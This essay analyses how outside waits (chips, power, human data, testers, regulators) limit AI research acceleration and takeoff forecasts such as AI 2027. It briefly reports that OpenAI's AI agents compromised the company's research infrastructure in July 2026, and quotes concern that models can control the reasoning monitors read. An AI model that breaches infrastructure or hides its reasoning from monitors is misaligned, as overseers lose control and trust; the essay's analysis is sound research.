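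How much time machine checking saves depends on what the next step needs. Suppose five results each build on the one before. If refereeing takes a year per result, the waiting adds up to five years, and a one-day machine check would cut that to five days. But if a person has to understand each proof before the next step can begin, and understanding it takes six months, the waiting still adds up to two and a half years.

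The reply is strongest for long technical arguments where the goal is clear from the start and only the statements of earlier results matter. It is weaker when the next idea comes from seeing why a proof works, or when someone has to choose the next question. AI systems may learn to see why proofs work and to choose questions, and they can read 17 million lines of code far faster than a person. But the AI results that Avigad and colleagues give as examples of work others built on, such as OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, also helped people understand the subject.

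## AI research: which outside waits lie on its path

AI researchers can often test an idea by running code and comparing scores, much as mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, so they don't have to wait for a referee or a patient to respond. But a test may use thousands of chips for weeks, and companies that develop AI models depend on outsiders for chips, electricity, and some of their training data and safety checks. Waiting for training data can delay the next experiment, while waiting for a power line only limits how fast a company's computing power grows.

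### From an idea to a released model

A new generation of a large AI model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Researchers think of possible improvements and try them out on small models.
2. Engineers collect, clean and generate training data.
3. In the main training run, the model learns from that data on thousands of chips for weeks or months.
4. In later training, the model practises tasks such as programming, and automatic tests or human graders score its answers.
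5. The company tests whether the model is dangerous, and may let outsiders test it too.
6. The company releases the model.
7. Users' behaviour and complaints show what to improve next.

AI can speed up the human part of most of these steps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes possible uses from choosing between research ideas to analysing results, and notes that large training runs can need constant monitoring and quick repairs. An AI system that monitors a run overnight can prevent days of delay, but the chips still have to do the calculations.

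Engineers can prepare data while the experiments run, and research on the next model doesn't have to wait for users' reactions to the current one. So the critical path to a release normally runs through the experiments, the main training run, later training and the safety tests. The path can be shorter for research, because a company's own researchers can start using a new model before its customers do.

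Model generations can also overlap. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. That gap is too short for a three-month training run and all the other steps, so if OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra from scratch, it must have started before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

### What outsiders hold up

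Contracts for chips, power and data are mostly private, so the durations in this table are rough estimates.

| Outside party | Typical wait | What it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Chip foundries, which make the processors | Several months per order | Growth in computing power |
| Memory makers | Several months, longer when they are sold out | Growth in computing power |
| Data-centre builders | One to three years | Growth in computing power |
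| Electricity grid operators | One year to more than five | Growth in computing power |
| Human data suppliers and expert graders | Days to weeks per batch | The next training step, if it needs their answers |
| Government or independent testers | Weeks to months | Release, or nothing if they report afterwards |
| Customers | Days for usage data, months for large buyers | Product improvements and income |

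Of the waits on outside people, only the wait for human data regularly delays the next research step. Suppose a company has lawyers grade a model's legal advice, retrains the model on their grades and then has them grade the new answers. The company has to wait for the lawyers in every round. In programming and mathematics, it can often avoid this wait by using automatic tests to grade the answers. It can also order many kinds of data early, but nobody can grade answers that the model hasn't given yet.

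Outside testing can take longer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As part of that work, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, about models from 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, so it can't have delayed work on those models or warned anyone at the time.

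Outsiders can also test a model before release, as METR (2025) did with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This delays the release only if everything else is ready before the testing finishes. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Evaluators who follow the work from the start should need less time at the end.

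### If all the human work took no time

A hypothetical schedule shows how much outside testing could matter. It assumes a main training run of three months, or 13 weeks. The other figures are also assumptions, since companies seldom publish how long each step takes. Data preparation adds no time because it runs alongside the experiments.

| Step | Human work (weeks) | Computer time (weeks) | Total (weeks) |
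|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and small experiments | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Main training run | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Later training | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| The company's own safety tests | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Preparing the release | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 24 | 47 |

If AI did all the human work instantly, the model would be ready after 24 weeks of computer time, a speedup of just under 2. The next table adds outside tests, run either after the company's own tests or in parallel, starting when the main training run ends. Eleven weeks is how long METR spent assessing Anthropic, although it studied the whole company rather than testing one model.

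| Outside testing | Original (weeks) | Instant human work (weeks) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 24 | 1.96 |
| 4 weeks, in series | 51 | 28 | 1.82 |
| 4 weeks, in parallel | 47 | 24 | 1.96 |
| 11 weeks, in series | 58 | 35 | 1.66 |
| 11 weeks, in parallel | 47 | 30 | 1.57 |

Four weeks of parallel testing adds no delay in either case. Eleven weeks adds no delay in the original schedule, where 16 weeks of other steps follow the main run, but it adds six weeks once automation has cut those steps to five weeks. But the testers start with an unfinished model, and later training can give it abilities they never saw, so they would probably have to repeat some tests at the end.

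Whether the company may use the model internally during the tests matters even more. Suppose it builds three generations in turn, each with the help of the one before, and each takes 24 weeks to build and then needs 11 weeks of outside tests in series. If the tests hold up only the release, the company can start using each model as soon as it is built, and it releases the third after 83 weeks. If the tests also hold up internal use, the 11-week wait delays every generation, and the third release comes after 105 weeks.

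The computer time isn't fixed either. If a better algorithm halved the calculations in the main run, the run would take 6.5 weeks and the whole schedule 17.5, which is 2.7 times faster than the original. The company might instead keep the three-month run and get a stronger model, like Gustafson's scientists, who used bigger machines to solve bigger problems. It can also skip the main run and improve an existing model by doing more of the later training, which takes only five weeks of computer time in this example, including the safety tests.

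### What five researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a similar case, in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times faster than a person, for 900 times as much mental work. Computing power would keep growing at its recent rate. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very unsure.

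Most of them saw the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more brainpower wouldn't bring an enormous speedup. Amdahl's formula shows how far apart the guesses are. If thinking becomes 30 times faster and nothing else changes, a twofold overall speedup means that 48% of the original time went on something other than thinking, while a 20-fold speedup means that only 2% did.

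The higher guesses are easier to believe if AI also makes each experiment more useful. It could catch subtle mistakes, stop hopeless runs early and read the entire research literature before choosing what to try. One researcher thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better ones could help a lot. Another thought people already choose well, and that random noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

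AI would speed up small experiments more than large ones, because writing the code for a small experiment often takes longer than running it. But results from small models may not hold for larger ones. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A company that tried the method only on small models might have dropped it.

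The five researchers named hardly any limits that involved waiting for an outside person to answer. The closest was collecting real-world data, for example to train robots. This may be partly because the question assumed a fully automated company, and the interviewers acknowledged that meetings with outsiders might be hard to automate. The interviewers also found all five researchers through their own contacts, and thought these views best represented people who expect fast progress.

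### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

The companies now publish figures on how much of this work AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, often from several agents running at once. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours making a discovery.

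Researchers' use of AI has grown fast. By October, it averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

The number of experiments per active researcher was also higher in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. AI probably helped, but OpenAI also had far more computing power by then. In line with Amdahl's argument, OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

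EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the success rates OpenAI published in November for different kinds of task.

| Task given to an agent | Success without human help | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46%, up from 23% | October, compared with March |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35%, up from 13% | October, compared with March |
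| Watching training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% | August to mid-October |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better agents. The gap between the last two rows matters for the schedule because if one necessary step still needs a person most of the time, that person's availability determines how fast the work goes, even when agents do the neighbouring steps alone.

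In the November figures, work on safety and alignment (research on making models behave as intended) grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI links this to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and a security incident in July. The figure comes from classifying people's contributions, which gives some idea of where their time goes, but it doesn't count all their hours, so it can't show how much time they spent waiting.

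One survey provides some evidence that computing power is not the only limit. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If extra human or AI work had no value without extra chips, nobody should be willing to give up chips to keep it. But the question was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of such effects. METR (2026) criticised a similar Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

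Agents have already shortened some waits inside OpenAI, because researchers who once had to wait for a colleague can now ask an agent at any hour. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels also fell.

Anthropic also reports, in *When AI builds itself*, that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that enters Anthropic's production software, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. The Decoder puts the share above 90% and adds that human code review has become the new bottleneck.

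The share of all research and development work is much lower. Claude led 26% of it in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long people would need for them, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. If that 26% took no time and all the work happened in sequence, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people must supervise. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude finds a fault in a data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use. How long the repair takes then depends on when the engineer answers.

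METR's study comes closest to measuring actual speed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

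That finding suggests that outside waits aren't slowing Anthropic's research much now. Others can't easily check this, though, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Progress on well-defined tasks may also overstate progress on the rest. And a bottleneck can stay hidden, as the instrument maker's sensor did, until the steps around it speed up.

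None of these figures measures how long a model takes from the first idea to release. Agent-workdays could double while a finished design waits three weeks for chips to become available, and the number of experiments could double while the main training run still takes three months. To find the waits, a company would have to record when each step was ready to start, when it started and what delayed it. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably get much of this information from their computer logs, and could publish the share of time spent waiting without revealing what they were working on.

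### When OpenAI restricted its own training

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI twice restricted its own research for security reasons. The restrictions were internal decisions rather than outside waits, but they are a rare example of what an AI company does when it can't continue its main work. A company waiting for an outside tester would face much the same question of what to do with its chips.

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with much stricter rules. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a later form of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Computing time for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Until 6 August, most of the work OpenAI still ran on Astra-class models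 was testing the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to move work on that model into a more secure environment. Over the following week, computing time for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Time for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that the other models had been using roughly three times as much computing time as the Astra class, since a 17.2% rise in their use replaced 85% of the loss. Astra-class work therefore went from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by only around 2%.

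Progress may have slowed even though the computers stayed busy. Researchers had presumably chosen the Astra work because they expected it to be the most useful. If an hour on the substitute work was worth half as much as an hour on the original, the loss in value would be about 9%, nearly four times the loss in computing time. Nobody has measured the value of the substitute work, and it could have been more useful than expected. Either way, anything that needed results from Astra still had to wait.

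The July and August restrictions had different effects, probably because the July restrictions hit a service that many projects shared, which left little else to switch to. The August restrictions applied to a single class of models, so researchers could use the chips elsewhere. An outside test of one model would be more like the August case, while a rule that stopped all large training runs until an inspector had visited would be more like the July one.

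Such rules could come. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be "increasingly … bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", because models can increasingly control the written reasoning that companies read to check on them, or solve problems without writing any. Pachocki wants outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the safety rules that companies now set for themselves. OpenAI would then need an outsider's agreement to end a pause like the one in July.

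### New chips take longer than new software

A company can improve its models with better software or with more and better chips. Better software runs on chips the company already has, so a researcher can test an idea on a small model by the next day. New chips have to be made in a foundry, packaged at another plant and installed in a data centre before they can train a model.

AI speeds up the design of chips far more than their manufacture. Wang mentions a claim by Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, of speedups of up to 50 times on one part of the design process. That figure covers only the time to a checked design, not the manufacturing that follows. A flawed design causes an especially long delay if it reaches the foundry, because the company then has to wait for manufacturing all over again. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with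 their first manufactured version, and 75% fell behind schedule. A software vendor sponsored the survey, but the results suggest that failed first versions and delays are common.

This example assumes 12 months of design, 5 of manufacturing and packaging, and 3 of testing and installation. Correcting a flawed design takes 2 months of work and another 5 of manufacturing.

| | Original (months) | Instant design (months) | Speedup |
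|---|---|---|---|
| First version works | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| First version has a flaw | 27 | 13 | 2.1 |
| AI finds the flaw before manufacturing | 27 | 8 | 3.4 |

In the last row, AI saves more time by preventing a second foundry run than by instantly correcting the design after the first. Drug developers have the same reason to catch a bad molecule before a trial. But even with a perfect design process, there are still eight months in which software can do little, and a new data centre can take longer than that.

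A long delivery time doesn't by itself slow growth. If a company orders 100,000 chips every month and each order takes a year, it still receives 100,000 chips every month. The delay matters when plans change. If AI suddenly makes research faster in January and the company doubles its orders, the additional chips don't arrive until the following January.

Until then the company can try to get chips from someone else. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI could therefore double its computing power by renting existing chips, if it could pay enough. Epoch AI thinks the largest companies may take a much bigger share within a few years. If they do, their growth will depend more directly on the world's chip production.

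Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has described a future in which AI fully designs its own successors and available computing power sets the pace almost entirely. Foundries and grid operators would then matter far more than they do now, though still not for every model. In the worked schedule, a company whose human work took no time would finish a generation in 24 weeks, so it could complete two generations on its old chips before the chips it ordered in January arrived.

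## What outside waits imply for takeoff forecasts

Forecasters often describe a takeoff with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes a year's worth of progress in 73 days, so a week of waiting matters little. At 2,000, the same progress takes less than four and a half hours, so a week of waiting would make up almost all of the total time.

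### AI 2027 and later forecasts

The best-known multipliers come from AI 2027, a scenario that a team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. It describes how AI could become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next by improving software without AI's help. They then estimated how much AI would speed up that work at each milestone. They left out growth in computing power because they expected software to improve too quickly for new chips to matter much.

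The median estimates in this table come from a summary by the software engineer Steve Newman, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply | 5 | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
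| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

The human-only times add up to about 117 years. If the multiplier rises smoothly between milestones, AI does the same work in about ten months.

The AI 2027 team didn't treat its scenario as a firm prediction. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median date had already moved later by the time they published, though the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

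The team has since replaced the fixed multipliers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calculates the speed of research from how well AI codes, how well it chooses and interprets experiments (its "research taste") and how much computing power the company has for experiments. Under AI 2027's median assumptions, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves, though more computing power and better coding also speed up research. Lifland still gave a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three.

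Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. It also accounts for a delay that earlier versions overlooked, since many software improvements take effect only after a company trains a model with them. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspected that the forecasting model was missing other serial steps, so he made the takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

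Other researchers ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress through better algorithms, data and code alone, which they call a software-driven intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If this ratio, r, is above 1, each improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next one come sooner. Estimates of r for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged.

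In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the probability of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast at roughly 20%. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli's model includes how well AI labour can replace human labour, but omits waiting and limits on computing power for training and experiments.

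### Adding a week of waiting

Suppose each year's worth of progress carries w days of waiting that faster work can't shorten. With a multiplier of m, the work takes 365/m days, so the overall multiplier becomes

365 / (365/m + w)

| Multiplier without waits | Time for a year's worth of progress | With 1 day of waiting | With 7 days | With 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
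| 10 | 36.5 days | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 14.6 days | 23 | 17 | 8.2 |
| 250 | 35 hours | 148 | 43 | 11.6 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 hours | 309 | 51 | 12.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 365 | 52 | 12.2 |

A week of waiting barely changes a multiplier of 5 but cuts a multiplier of 2,000 to 51. It also removes most of the difference between the last two milestones, because with that wait, going from 250 to 2,000 makes progress only 1.2 times faster.

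AI 2027 forecasts a takeoff that makes 117 years' worth of progress in ten months. If each year's worth of progress also required a week of waiting on outside people, the takeoff would take about 27 months longer, or 37 months in total. The last stage would account for 22 of the added months because it contains 95 of the 117 years. The early part would hardly change, with the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher taking five months instead of four.

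Nobody has measured w, and the week is only an example. The AI 2027 team also told Newman that its forecast already accounts for bottlenecks. If so, subtracting the waits again would count them twice, but the table is still useful because its second column gives the most waiting that each multiplier can include. For a true multiplier of 250, all the waits in a year's worth of progress must fit into 35 hours, even if the work takes no time.

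Lifland's instinct was to treat data collection separately from the multipliers, because AI companies' researchers and engineers don't usually do it themselves. Yet waiting for human data is the outside delay most likely to hold up the next step of AI research.

At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks, which is too short for a three-month training run. They think later training or better algorithms could help, but don't know how far either can go. They say they have no direct evidence on how much time-intensive steps could limit progress.

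### More progress from each round trip

The formula treats w as fixed, which assumes that total waiting time grows in proportion to progress. But a project waits because it needs answers from outside people, so w is the number of round trips per year's worth of progress multiplied by the average length of each one. Better judgement can lower w by reducing the number of round trips.

Suppose a year's worth of progress now takes seven round trips of one day each. If AI chooses its questions so well that each answer brings ten times as much progress, w falls from 7 days to 0.7. A multiplier of 250 then drops to 169 instead of 43, and 2,000 drops to 414 instead of 51. But w could also rise, because each step forward may take more experiments and more questions to outsiders as the easy ideas run out.

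Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on better judgement in their answer to Amdahl's law. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments far better than people but carries them out no faster. They argued that even if carrying out experiments took half of the researchers' time, research could go more than twice as fast, because each experiment would be more informative.

There is some evidence that judgement matters this much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. The sample is small and the guess concerns human abilities, so it is weak evidence about how far the gains would continue beyond them.

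Good judgement reduces the round trips that researchers choose to make, but not necessarily those that a rule requires. Suppose a government requires 11 weeks of testing for each new generation of a model before the company may use it for research. If each generation brings half a year's worth of progress, w is 154 days and the multiplier cannot exceed 2.4. If each generation brings ten years' worth, w is about 8 days and the limit is 47. The company could reduce its waiting by making fewer, larger jumps, but the testers would then face a much bigger change each time, and the government probably wanted smaller ones.

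### Newman's objection

Newman argued that speedups of hundreds or thousands of times are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of AI research. In one example, AI research has 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI hardly helps with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays as slow as before, and the research as a whole can't go more than 100 times faster. Newman listed activities that people tend to forget, such as cleaning data, designing tests and supervising training runs, and expected AI to be bad at some of them for a long time.

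Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI 2027's milestones rule this out by definition. A superhuman AI researcher has to match or beat people at any activity that would otherwise hold it back, and it works about 30 times faster than they do. Even if it did the ten stubborn activities no better than a person, they would take a thirtieth of the time, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt said that if Newman thought AI would struggle with some activities, they really disagreed about how long it would take to build such an AI.

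Lifland added that research taste carries over fairly well from one field to another. He also didn't expect coding to be automated very far ahead of less tidy skills, because months-long coding projects are also full of vague intermediate steps.

Newman accepted much of this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had misunderstood how broad the milestones were, and no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress once AI reached them. But he thought AI might take longer to reach milestones that broad. He still doubted that research could speed up so much while supplies of computing power, human data and human experts stayed roughly the same.

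Greenblatt's reply works well for tasks inside the company, but it doesn't remove outside waits. An AI that thinks 30 times faster than a person can write to a supplier 30 times sooner, but the supplier still takes a week to answer. Greenblatt made a similar exception when he said that researchers who work ten times faster finish ten times sooner if nothing in their environment holds them up. He was thinking of limited computing power, and he thought much better choices and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He still considered AI 2027's multipliers too high, though he thought its estimates of how long humans alone would take were somewhat too long.

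One person who replied to Newman's second post imagined an AI company whose researchers think and write code 100 times more slowly than real ones. They argued that it would surely fall far behind OpenAI, even with the same computers, so much faster researchers should bring a similarly large gain. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with researchers who are ten times slower or a tenth as many.

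With fixed waits, however, slowing the work down changes the total time by a larger factor than speeding it up equally. If a year-long project consists of 358 days of work and 7 days of waiting, doing the work 100 times slower makes the project about 98 times slower, while doing it 100 times faster makes the project only about 35 times faster. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that researchers' speed matters today, but weaker evidence about how much an enormous increase in speed would help.

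### Moving money and moving time

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general version of the argument. Jones models research as a large set of tasks and combines them with an average that gives the most weight to the tasks that get the least done:

progress = (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), where θ is below zero

Here r is how much of a task gets done, and θ sets how badly a weak task holds back the rest. At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, the same kind of average as in Amdahl's law. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest task counts.

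Suppose people do all the tasks at first and r is 1 for each, so progress is also 1. AI then takes over a share γ of the tasks, becomes infinitely good at them and costs almost nothing. The limit follows in four steps:

1. On the automated tasks r becomes infinite. Because θ is negative, r^θ falls to zero, which means that these tasks no longer hold anything back.
2. The organisation moves the money it used to spend on them to the remaining tasks. Each of these now gets 1/(1 − γ) times as much work.
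3. The average of r^θ is therefore (1 − γ) × (1/(1 − γ))^θ, or (1 − γ)^(1 − θ).
4. Raising this to the power 1/θ gives the largest possible speedup, (1 − γ)^((1 − θ)/θ).

If AI automates half the tasks, research can go at most 4 times faster when θ = −1, and this limit approaches 2 times as θ falls towards minus infinity.

Much of that gain comes from the second step, which works for money but often not for time. A company that saves a million dollars on design can spend it on more laboratory staff, but it can't use six months saved on design to shorten a regulator's review. When no savings can be moved to the remaining tasks, r stays at 1 for those tasks and the limit is (1 − γ)^(1/θ).

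| Share of tasks automated | θ = −1, money moves | θ = −1, nothing moves | θ towards minus infinity, money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

The middle column matches Amdahl's law. Outside waits fall between the first two columns, and their cause determines where. Money can shorten some queues, as it did at the FDA in the 1990s, but it can't shorten a two-year survival trial.

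Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that found θ below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical one. That study looked at differences between people on research teams, so its estimate may not carry over to AI. Jones also points out that computers made some tasks enormously faster without speeding up the overall work nearly as much. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly that much faster.

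Large speedups are still possible in this model if AI takes over enough different tasks. In one of Jones's examples, with θ = −1 and machines already receiving a third of research spending, AI has to take over about half of people's current tasks before a tenfold speedup becomes possible. If AI does 90% of those tasks infinitely well, research can go 225 times faster.

Forethought applies almost the same formula to AI research, holding computing power fixed. With a value of θ typical of manufacturing, −0.4, AI software could improve at most about 6 times faster than today. At −0.2, the limit is about 30 times. Forethought thinks even 30 is probably too low, because AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and look for methods that need less computing power. A factory has fewer such options. Forethought gives a tentative 10–40% chance that better software alone could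 have the same effect as 100,000 times more training computing power in under a year.

### Limits to working in parallel

An AI company could run millions of AI researchers at once, and in standard growth models, each doubling of their number raises the pace of progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that progress would scale this way, because two teams that make the same discovery are no more useful than one, and some steps can't begin until others are finished. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test several rounds of improvements.

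Trammell therefore adds the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining research, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. How fast these tools improve determines what happens after AI automates research:

| How fast the tools improve | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the amount of research effort | It accelerates as the standard models predict |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology as a whole | It still accelerates without limit, but more slowly |
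| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may grow at a higher rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising |

Trammell says that how fast the tools improve is an important question that few people have studied. One way to measure it would be to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and see when adding agents stops helping.

Outside waits push towards the last row, because a company's own tools can't remove a limit that someone else sets. If each step needs an answer that takes a week, a company can complete 52 dependent steps a year, whether it has a hundred AI researchers or a billion. If each step improves its product by 5%, the product becomes almost 13 times better every year. That is extremely fast, but progress doesn't accelerate unless the company learns to get more out of each answer or gets answers sooner.

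### Faster software, faster science and faster economic change

"Takeoff" can mean faster progress in AI software, in science and technology, or faster change across the whole economy. Waiting on outside people affects forecasts of each to very different degrees.

AI software research has the fewest outside waits, so these waits are a weak argument against a multiplier of 5 or 10, unless governments introduce new checks. They are a better argument against a multiplier of 250, because waits that nobody notices today would matter at that speed.

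Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that outperforms people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Pure mathematics depends much less on these, so progress there could be very fast.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a bolder forecast in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup. That looks hard to reconcile with drug development, where a drug would reach the regulator only 1.6 times as fast even if all the work before human trials were instant.

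But the two figures measure different things. Companies can develop many drugs side by side, so medicine could produce ten times as many treatments per decade even if each one took almost as long as before. Progress that builds on earlier results is harder to speed up. Almost seven generations of drugs fit into a century at the usual 15 years each. Only one would fit into a decade if the work before human trials took no time, and three would fit if the trials were also as short as those of the cancer drug adagrasib.

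Amodei also argued that trials are slow largely because they test drugs that barely work. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove that it works. If recruitment time also fell to a quarter, and the work before human trials took no time, a drug would reach the regulator about 2.4 times as fast. The speedup would still be well short of tenfold, because patients would need to take the drug for just as long and the gaps between trials would remain. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on many drugs moving forward at once, and on regulators accepting earlier signs that a drug works.

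Economic change also has to wait for customers, workers and organisations to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think how soon the effects appear will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change.

Kapoor and Narayanan hold an earlier version of this view, claiming that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI 2027 team at AI Futures Project, disputes both claims. The evidence on waits supports Kapoor and Narayanan on the first claim and the AI 2027 team on the second. AI software could improve very quickly inside a few companies while hospitals and banks take years to change how they work.

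Jones adds that slow sectors can hold back the economy even when most sectors speed up, which he calls a double bottleneck. Suppose productivity growth becomes ten times faster in four-fifths of the economy and doesn't change in the rest. If sectors combine like a harmonic mean, overall growth becomes only 3.6 times faster. That would still transform people's lives, since Jones calculates that even raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years.

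### Why waits could stop a very fast takeoff

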